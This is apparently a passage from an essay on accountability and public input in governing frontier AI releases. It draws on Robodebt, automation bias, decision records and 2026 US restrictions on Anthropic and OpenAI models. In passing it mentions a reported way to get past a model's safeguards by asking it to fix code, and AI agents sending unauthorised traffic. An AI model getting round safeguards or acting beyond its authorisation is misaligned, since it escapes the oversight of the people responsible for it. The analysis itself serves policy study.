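Stopping is not always the safe choice, as the hospital example shows, but like an expert panel's temporary orders, a stop is usually easier to justify than an approval. A stop only briefly delays the agency's final decision, whereas an automated approval exposes outsiders to a risk that nobody with the right to decide for them has accepted.

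This difference disappears if an agency releases every model that the system doesn't block. The system is then in effect approving releases, without any of the evidence that would justify giving it that power. When TCAS gives no alert, pilots still need the controller's clearance to descend. An agency should similarly need its own reasons for approving a model, and should have people examine some of the models that the system didn't flag.

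A block could also turn into a ban if nobody reviewed it. To prevent this, reviews could have a deadline, and missing it would send the case to a more senior official, who would have to decide and give reasons. This would be better than letting the block expire, because a busy agency would then end up approving models by accident.

The system's powers may also grow. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful system more and more tasks, crises to push it beyond its original role, and unclear boundaries to make this easy. An excellent record of halting jobs would be no evidence that a monitor could approve releases, though it might make the monitor seem the natural choice. Before giving a system any new power, an agency could run it in the background for a year, record its verdicts before people make their own decisions, and compare the two. This would be a serious test for decisions that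 come up thousands of times a year, but for frontier releases it would add perhaps a few dozen cases.

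## Who answers for a decision, and who can challenge it

If an agency approves a model and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital, people will ask who made the decision and whether that person will face any consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

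The forum could be a parliament, a court, an inspector or a professional body. It needn't impose the consequences itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Consequences can also be informal, such as a ruined reputation. But Bovens doesn't count publishing information as accountability, because nobody in particular has to read it or ask about it. An AI company that posts a 200-page system card is being transparent but isn't yet accountable in this sense.

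### Panels, auditors and AI systems

Suppose a panel votes 4–1 to advise an agency that it can approve a model, and the model is later used in an attack. The agency says it followed the experts, and the experts say they only gave advice. Bovens calls this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it.

A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for their own part. Holding every member equally to account suits a small group that decides together, such as a cabinet, but on a release panel it would punish dissenters for a release they opposed. Judging each panel member separately is fairer, provided someone has recorded the votes and reasons. For the agency, it makes more sense to start with its head, because legislators can't trace every memo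 and the head can question the staff who wrote them.

An outside auditor is a forum for the company it examines. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic explains itself, and METR asks questions and publishes a judgement. Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations, so even this voluntary arrangement counts as accountability. It is a weak form because METR has only its readers to back its judgement, while an ombudsman usually has the support of a parliament. The auditor should also answer to a forum that can ask why it missed something.

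An AI system that assesses models could write explanations and answer questions, but a forum can't fine it, dismiss it or harm its career. The people who chose to rely on it therefore have to answer to the forum. They should be able to say why they used the system, how often it was wrong when they tested it, and who could have overruled it, but they needn't defend every verdict.

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Bovens's conditions to six ways of governing AI. Rost rates accountability as strong in the American regulation of AI medical devices, where manufacturers submit evidence before sale, committees discuss it in public and the regulator can order recalls. He rates it as strained for sentencing software, because neither the developer nor the court system has to justify an error before any regular forum. These are one person's ratings. Still, the poor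 rating for sentencing software reflects the lack of an institution to question those responsible, rather than any difficulty in understanding the software, which is simple enough for any statistician to check.

### When nobody is to blame, or the wrong person is

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. Its makers can't predict how it will behave and its operators can't fully control it, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

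If an AI judge overlooks a model's deception, the judge's developer may have had no way to foresee that error. But the agency using the judge knew that it made mistakes, and chose to rely on it anyway. Similarly, we hold people responsible for keeping a dangerous dog even if they couldn't have predicted which visitor it would bite. There is a real gap in responsibility when we ask who deserves moral blame for a particular error, but the gap is much smaller when we ask who must explain the error, pay for the harm and fix the procedure, because an organisation can do all of that even if none of its staff are morally to blame.

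The opposite danger is that people blame someone because it is convenient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the machine and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done little about their tendency to grow complacent. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever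 its own system was in control. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The driver did fail at the job and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed the job so that the driver had to watch a machine that almost always worked and step in within seconds when it didn't, which people are known to do badly. An official who signs 40 AI-drafted risk assessments a week would be in much the same position.

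### Whether human sign-off catches machine errors

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a computer's wrong suggestions and to overlook problems it doesn't point out. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer gave no alert, the students who had it missed 41% of the problems, while students without it missed 3% of the same problems.

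Experts are better than students at catching an AI system's errors, but they still miss too many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Most of the radiologists did not become suspicious, even though the errors were more common than they would be in a good commercial system.

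There is some evidence on the other side from a Pennsylvania county, where staff who screen calls about child abuse use a computer's risk score to help decide which families to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

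This suggests that sign-off works better when reviewers have evidence of their own. A manager who reads only an AI system's summary of 2,000 transcripts can't notice what the summary left out. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the requirement gives flawed systems unwarranted approval. His conclusion is too pessimistic as a general rule, given the Pennsylvania result, but it is a good reason to test sign-off before relying on it. An agency could slip 20 draft reports with known errors in among the real ones each year and count how many the signatory sends back.

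### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates decisions and its forums don't work. From 2015, the welfare department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match, it asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove their earnings, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

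In a simplified example of the mistake, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The system averages the student's A$26,000 income over the whole year and assumes earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the student appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department therefore demands A$5,200, although the student owes nothing.

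Officials had used averages before Robodebt, but a person had usually looked into the discrepancy first. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

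The disputed step was a division, so people could see the problem without understanding artificial intelligence. Lazar uses the case to show the value of explaining which rule a system applies. Once lawyers knew the rule, they could see that the department had no right to use it.

Several people and institutions identified the problem years before the scheme ended. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. From the same year, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department neither changed its practice nor appealed to the tribunal's higher level, which did publish its decisions. When a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department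 recalculated it as zero, which left the judge nothing to decide. The department didn't concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

The department was formally accountable to the tribunal, the courts, an ombudsman and parliament. But people could win an appeal against their own debt without anyone having to defend the rule behind it, and the royal commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman about whether the scheme was legal. An appeals system for AI decisions therefore needs to publish its rulings and require the agency to apply them to similar cases. Otherwise the agency can concede to the few people who appeal and keep applying the same rule to everyone else.

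The consequences came slowly and fell mostly on taxpayers, who paid for the refunds and compensation. In 2024, Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had already left the public service couldn't be demoted or fined.

### A named owner, a record and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every important decision about frontier AI have a named owner, so that responsibility for it is not lost within an organisation. The owner would be a person with defined authority who can later be asked why they made the decision. These decisions would include releases and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

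Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The company would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary that named the decision's owner. The challengers' names would stay private so that a junior engineer could object without risking their career.

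If things went badly wrong, a review would judge how the owner made the decision, not how it turned out. Even after a disaster, an owner would have a defence if they had disclosed the evidence and answered a warning in writing, but not if they had ignored the warning. This rule is sensible because people who expect punishment for every bad outcome tend to avoid difficult cases, like surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low.

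A named owner could still become a moral crumple zone. If a company names a safety manager who can't delay a launch, the record will only make it easier to blame the manager. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly guard against this by asking for proof that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or a statement that nobody has. Earlier research gives some support to personal answerability. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, although the participants were again in a simulation and had no product to launch.

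Under the proposal, companies would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months and one team needs six months to check each. After two years, the laboratory has built six models and the team has checked three, the newest of which was finished a year earlier. Hiring more teams would clear the backlog, but each result would still arrive two months after the next model was finished.

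Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". They treat the time spent on building and checking as a warning sign, and the company would also commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before it takes the next step. They don't claim that checking must always be faster than building, or that a long check proves a model safe. Delays matter, as events at OpenAI showed this year, when engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

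A laboratory could start publishing all this next week without slowing down or revealing how its models work, which is the proposal's main attraction. Its main limit is that publication doesn't give any outsider the power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add that power later by contract, and eventually by law, since a laboratory could withdraw from a contract just when it mattered. They openly acknowledge other unsolved problems. The supervisor would depend on the laboratory for information, large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones, and a person assigned to stop a system can't do so in time if it acts faster than they can. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may profit if the idea is widely adopted.

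### Why those in power owe an explanation

A decision record explains a decision to a supervisor. Lazar argues that people who govern others also owe an explanation to the political community as a whole, even more than to whoever lost the case.

The argument starts from the idea that officials have the right to decide because citizens have authorised them to. Authorisation resembles consent. Your consent to an operation means little if nobody told you what the surgeon would do, and you can't sensibly withdraw it if you never learn what is happening. Similarly, citizens who can't find out how officials use a power can't really give or withdraw their authorisation. Lazar adds, much as Christiano does, that people who can't tell whether an agency treats them as equals don't stand in an equal relationship with it.

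The explanation should identify the rule, the evidence and the people responsible, and show whether officials treated similar cases alike. It should also let citizens trace the power to decide back, step by step, to a body they elected.

The strongest objection to requiring an explanation is that sound outcomes are enough. If a secret review reliably kept dangerous models off the market, most people might be happy without one. Lazar replies that this argument would also justify a wise dictator, and that unaccountable power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run. The public would also have to trust that the outcomes were sound, because nobody learns whether a blocked model would have done harm.

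In a weaker reply, Lazar compares a community that relies on decisions it can't understand to a person who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well. But the horoscope reader is lucky, whereas a good review would be reliable. A fairer comparison is with someone who follows an excellent doctor's advice without understanding it, and we don't usually think that person has lost control of their life. This is reasonable because the patient can check the doctor's qualifications, ask questions and go elsewhere, none of which the public can do with a secret review.

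### The American government's review of models in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer these models for up to 30 days of government review. The order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

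Ten days later, at 5:21pm on June 12, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

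In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of this, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. A senior official gave Fox Business a different account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official blamed the company's response to the problem and said it had damaged the administration's trust.

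The public can't tell who was right. It has a detailed statement from a company with a lot of money at stake and a short reply from an unnamed official. The secrecy also hurts the government, because if it had strong evidence, it has received no credit for acting on it.

The government partly cleared Mythos 5 in late June, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on June 30 and customers got both models back on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days and the shutdown lasted 19.

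While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported on June 26 that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part.

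After more tests and meetings, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how to release their models (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

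That answer is a serious problem for accountability. OpenAI had said that a staggered launch wasn't its preferred way to release models, so it could say the decision was the government's, and the government could say it was OpenAI's. If nobody admits to making the decision, Congress and others have no one to question about it.

Neither restriction came from the process in the executive order, although people often discuss them together.

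| Event | Basis | Part of the order's process? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | A Commerce Department directive, probably under export control law | No |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, from June 26 to the July 9 launch | A request that OpenAI accepted | No, the framework wasn't finished |
| Voluntary review framework, finished by early August | Section 3 of the order | Yes |

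The government never published the directive to Anthropic or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for certain customers, but had never used it so broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the suspension as a separate approach from the order, which forbids mandatory licensing. The order therefore did not prevent the government from shutting down a product under a different law.

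### The case for secrecy and De Mooy's five questions

The administration has some good reasons for secrecy. A company that knew the exact test could train its model to pass. Describing a bypass could teach criminals to use it, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA could help a foreign government decide what to build. Companies also want the government to protect their trade secrets.

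These reasons apply to the tests and the evidence, but hardly to the rules of the process, which the order didn't classify. Yet when the White House finished the framework, an official told Axios that unclassified material wasn't necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but companies the White House hadn't invited to its meetings didn't know what the framework contained.

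De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some details must stay secret. The essay points out that, under export rules, the government long published the encryption key length or processor speed that triggered the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy then asks what a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could find out about the new process, which by September was very little.

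| De Mooy's question | What was public by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Press reports of a vague definition; the threshold is classified |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days; nothing about extensions or missed deadlines |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | No official list or criteria |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No published route of appeal |
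| What will the public be told, and when? | No commitment to report on reviews |

De Mooy wrote in early August, and on September 9 Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that sources still had no answers about how to engage the government, who reviews the models or which models count. According to one description of the definition, the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they were making one. As Axios had reported in August, the framework also involves officials from various parts of the administration instead of a single office, which worsens the problem of many hands.

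De Mooy wants a review to end in release if the government misses its deadline, unless the government names a legal power to continue the restriction and explains why it is using that power. This is right for a voluntary review, because an agency with no legal power to stop a release shouldn't be able to block one by missing a deadline. A licensing agency that has that power should instead pass late cases to a more senior official.

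Lazar suggests that members of Congress could hear the secret details in private, but the public would still need to know that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. De Mooy argues that classification should never cover those facts, and attackers would probably gain little from them.

### Appeals when the evidence is secret or time is short

Anthropic could negotiate with the government in June, but it had no obvious independent body to appeal to. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Commerce Department regulations generally allow an appeal to a senior official, but that official works for the same department. De Mooy calls for, at minimum, an appeal to another authority, with written reasons that withhold only what national security requires.

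Courts have found ways to let companies challenge decisions that rest on secret evidence. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have given Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not give Ralls the right to see the classified evidence, and it did not question the president's judgement about national security. But a company that has seen the unclassified evidence can at least point out factual mistakes.

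In some security cases, British courts appoint a *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person who can't. The main weakness is that advocates usually can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it. This would be a particular problem with AI, because the people best able to explain why a safeguard bypass is harmless often work for the AI company. An AI tribunal could therefore let a few of the company's engineers obtain clearance and see the technical evidence. It should also have technical members, since a judge alone can't evaluate a hacking demonstration.

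In urgent cases, the hearing can come after the stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, along with a fast appeal. A named official might order a 72-hour stop and immediately give the company a written outline of the reasons. To extend the stop, the official would have to persuade the tribunal, which would hold a full hearing within a week. A model that runs on the company's own servers could stay restricted until then, because the company can restore access in minutes if it wins. The tribunal should also be able to narrow an order, for instance by blocking one kind of request instead of cutting off every hospital and bank that uses the model.

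Developers shouldn't be the only ones who can appeal, because they have no reason to challenge a wrongful approval. The people in danger may not know that a review is taking place, so the tribunal could appoint another advocate with clearance to argue their side before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights.

A tribunal like this could have dealt with much of the Fable 5 dispute quickly. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. Two engineers with security clearance could have given the same code to each model and compared the results in a day or two. If the other models had found the flaws, the government would have needed a better reason to keep Fable 5 offline for 18 days. If they hadn't, Anthropic would have lost its best argument, and the public would have had some reason to believe the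 shutdown was justified.

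## Public input and public acceptance

A tribunal lets people challenge a decision about one model. The public can also have a say earlier, in deciding how much risk to accept and what models must never do. What the public should contribute at that stage is a separate question from what makes people accept the resulting decisions. A government could follow the public's wishes closely and still face protests, or ignore them and meet no resistance because few people were paying attention.

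*Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes three arguments for leaving decisions about AI to experts: science settles questions by evidence instead of votes, popular accounts exaggerate both the dangers and the benefits of AI, and some decisions can't wait for a debate. These are good reasons to leave technical findings to experts, but much weaker reasons to exclude the public from choosing a risk threshold. Ter-Minassian favours combining expertise with public input, partly because many decisions about AI concern effects that anyone can understand.

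### Comments, surveys, assemblies and votes

In a comment period, an agency or company publishes a draft and anyone can reply. American agencies generally have to answer significant points people raise, but they don't have to follow the majority. That is sensible, because comments are easy to fake in large numbers. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a federal proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million of them.

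A survey of a random sample is harder to flood, but people may form their opinions only seconds before answering. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the *deliberative poll* as a response to this problem. A sample of the public answers questions, learns about the subject, discusses it in small groups and then answers again. The second set of answers shows what people might think if they had time to consider the matter, though the organisers still choose the questions.

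Learning about an issue can change people's answers considerably. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues report a deliberative poll they ran in Norway on using AI to help decide where refugees live, who gets help finding work and who gets parole. Participants were more supportive of these uses overall after learning about them. The study had a control group, so the change probably wasn't due to something in the news.

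A *mini-public* is a group of citizens selected by lot who study a question and give a recommendation. France's climate convention of 2019 brought together 150 people for seven sessions over several months and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without a filter". Ter-Minassian reports that the government didn't adopt most of them in their original form. Some members also felt the experts were steering them. So even a well-funded assembly with a president's promise behind it may have limited influence.

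A vote can include everyone and bind the people in charge, but whether it does depends on its terms. In December 2012, Facebook let its users vote on policy changes that included abolishing such votes. About 670,000 people took part, and 88% opposed the changes. Under Facebook's rules, the result would bind the company only if 30% of users voted, which would have taken some 300 million votes, and Facebook went ahead with the changes. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout for the failure, but no company could realistically have expected to reach the 30% threshold.

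| Form | Who takes part | What they learn first | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment period | Anyone who hears about it and has time to reply | Whatever they look up | No, though an agency may have to respond |
| Survey | A sample, minus those who don't answer | Very little | No |
| Deliberative poll | A sample willing to spend a day or more | Briefings and other people's arguments | Usually not |
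| Citizens' assembly | Dozens or hundreds of people, chosen by lot from volunteers | Days or months of evidence | Usually not |
| Vote | Everyone eligible who turns out | Whatever the campaigns tell them | It can |

Organisers can combine these forms. The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which ended in 2022, had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, along with national panels and an online platform. According to Fortune (2023), the platform had 5 million visitors and 700,000 people took part in events. The number of visitors is a weak measure of public input, since a visitor may have read one page and left.

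### What AI companies have asked the public

The best-known public input exercise by an AI company is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on each other's, casting some 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models were about equally capable, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

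Anthropic's experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules that the public helped write. But Anthropic chose the participants, merged and selected the statements, and decided what to do with the result. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should release the model, or how much risk of catastrophe they would accept.

Companies have since consulted far more people. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held two smaller forums on generative AI. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Yet a small team at Anthropic wrote Claude's new constitution of January 2026, with help from a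 handful of outside experts and the model itself. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, thinks the companies have shown that large consultations work and now lack only the will to use them. That is fair for chatbot rules, but none of these exercises tested whether the public could help set limits on releases.

On September 14, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself and opened a six-week public comment period. The draft forbids the models to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or resist being shut down, and users can't override these rules. Microsoft plans to revise the code based on the responses and use it to guide its models from 2027, according to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*.

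Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had worked on the draft for five to six months before consulting the public. By then the main choices were in place, so the public was more likely to change the wording of a rule than the priorities behind it. The consultation could still be worthwhile, and Microsoft could show this by publishing the main objections next to the final text and explaining which ones it accepted.

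### Forty citizens in Lausanne

One of the best-documented recent exercises on AI is a Swiss citizens' assembly that EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 completed questionnaires, and 177 respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants by a weighted lottery, which gave volunteers from otherwise underrepresented groups a better chance of selection.

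Only 2.5% of the people invited were available for selection. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the political right. The lottery corrected some of these differences, but not differences that nobody measured, such as how much people already cared about AI.

The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. The proposals are advisory, and none sets a risk threshold or specifies who should approve a frontier model.

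EPFL's AI Center helped pay for the assembly, and one of its professors gave the introductory talk. The participants later recommended lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients. This is not evidence of manipulation, since people can sensibly support research after hearing from a good researcher, and a separate association ran the discussions. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they would probably have given a similar rating if a friendly professor had left out an important argument, because they wouldn't have known it was missing. An assembly on frontier releases should let critics and supporters of the industry choose some of the speakers.

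### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would give a mini-public more influence. Its members would be 100 Americans chosen by lot, serving for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

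Selecting a constitution is much easier than drafting one, and a group of ordinary people could do it well with good advice. The government's testing centre would analyse the submissions and could recall the council if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate. Companies could refuse to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up such a lucrative customer. Abiri's stricter proposal would have the public draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and would require or strongly encourage every frontier developer in the country to use it.

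A company could pick whichever of Frazier's three constitutions restricted it least. The council's most important decision would therefore be how weak a constitution it could tolerate. Industry experts would also help write the briefing, so they could influence the council before it saw any options.

A constitution also covers only part of what matters for a release. It can prohibit a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but someone still has to decide whether the model obeys reliably enough. A similar council could help with this if experts gave it several risk thresholds and explained the deaths, expense and delays to medicines that each would probably cause. The council would recommend one, and the legislature would adopt it or publicly explain why not. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly in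 Britain. Such an assembly could revisit the choice of threshold as models improve.

### Lafont's objection to mini-publics

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that giving mini-publics the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose and can't remove.

Suppose a council of 100 citizens spends three months learning about AI, and 70 of them conclude that the public should accept a 1% risk, while polls show that 70% of the public want a stricter limit. The teaching was meant to change how the members think, so even if they are a fair sample of the population, they no longer think like it. Supporters of the council can argue that its members are now better informed, but that is an argument from expertise, and the other citizens never agreed to obey people who had attended the briefings.

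Lafont accepts that mini-publics can be useful in other ways. They can challenge a majority opinion, warn people that a policy doesn't match what they would want on reflection, or start a debate on a neglected subject. In each case the rest of the public still has to be persuaded.

A council that set a national risk threshold would have more power than a jury, which decides a single case under laws that others have made. It would also be less accountable than a parliamentary committee, whose members voters can replace. These differences weaken the argument that we should accept such a council because we already defer to small groups like juries and committees.

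Deference to the council needn't be blind, because the council can publish its reasons and a legislature or the voters can have the last word. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In 2024, however, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care, a subject on which another assembly had recommended changes. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the vote wasn't a clean test of support for its recommendations, but it still suggests that nobody should assume the public would have reached the same verdict as an assembly.

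People now have to defer to companies, whose executives they didn't choose either, so a council would probably be an improvement. But Lafont's objection would still apply to it, and having the council advise an elected legislature instead would avoid the objection with few drawbacks.

### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

Johannes Himmelreich objects more broadly, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), to the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, and gives five reasons. First, much of AI doesn't exercise the kind of power that needs democratic justification. Second, legislatures, courts and agencies already govern much of it. Third, participation takes a lot of time and money, which can itself lead to injustice. Fourth, a process devoted to AI can miss moral problems outside that focus. Fifth, wider participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices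 that lead people to call for it.

The Lausanne assembly took 160 days of participants' time, not counting staff time, to produce one set of advisory proposals. If every major release needed an assembly, people with free weekends would have more influence than parents working two jobs. An AI company could also easily send people to every public meeting.

The first two reasons are weaker for frontier releases than for most AI, because a dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it, and American institutions have mostly left companies to limit that danger. Until those institutions act, public participation isn't redundant.

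Himmelreich proposes instead to make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic. This is compatible with occasional mini-publics. A legislature could call one every few years to advise on the threshold, and leave individual releases to an agency that explains its decisions and hears appeals. That would meet most of Himmelreich's objections, because the public would spend its limited time on the threshold, which is the decision specialists are least entitled to make.

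### When AI summarises what the public wants

AI could greatly reduce the work of public consultation. A language model can summarise a million comments overnight, which is more than any person could read. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" is designed to help small groups find common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and the system drafts several statements that might express the group's shared views. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and puts forward the one that ranks highest overall. The members criticise this statement and the system revises it. In experiments by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

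Landemore would use chatbots for a worldwide consultation, since they already reach more than a billion people. The consultation could produce a first draft of a global constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online and correct it. After that, it would go through national assemblies, referendums where possible and a final global assembly. Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models have values of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that found frontier models often express more extreme views than the average person in any of 88 countries.

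She replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that people later corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. The comparison supports treating a flawed first draft as a starting point, but it is a weaker argument for letting AI companies run the consultation, because they would be asking the public how to regulate the companies themselves.

A summary also depends on how the system combines people's views. Suppose two groups with different outlooks, one of 700 people and one of 300, vote on two rules. A firm rule, "Forbid any release with more than a 1% risk of disaster", gets 80% support in the large group and 20% in the small one. A vague rule, "Companies should take great care before a release", gets 90% in both.

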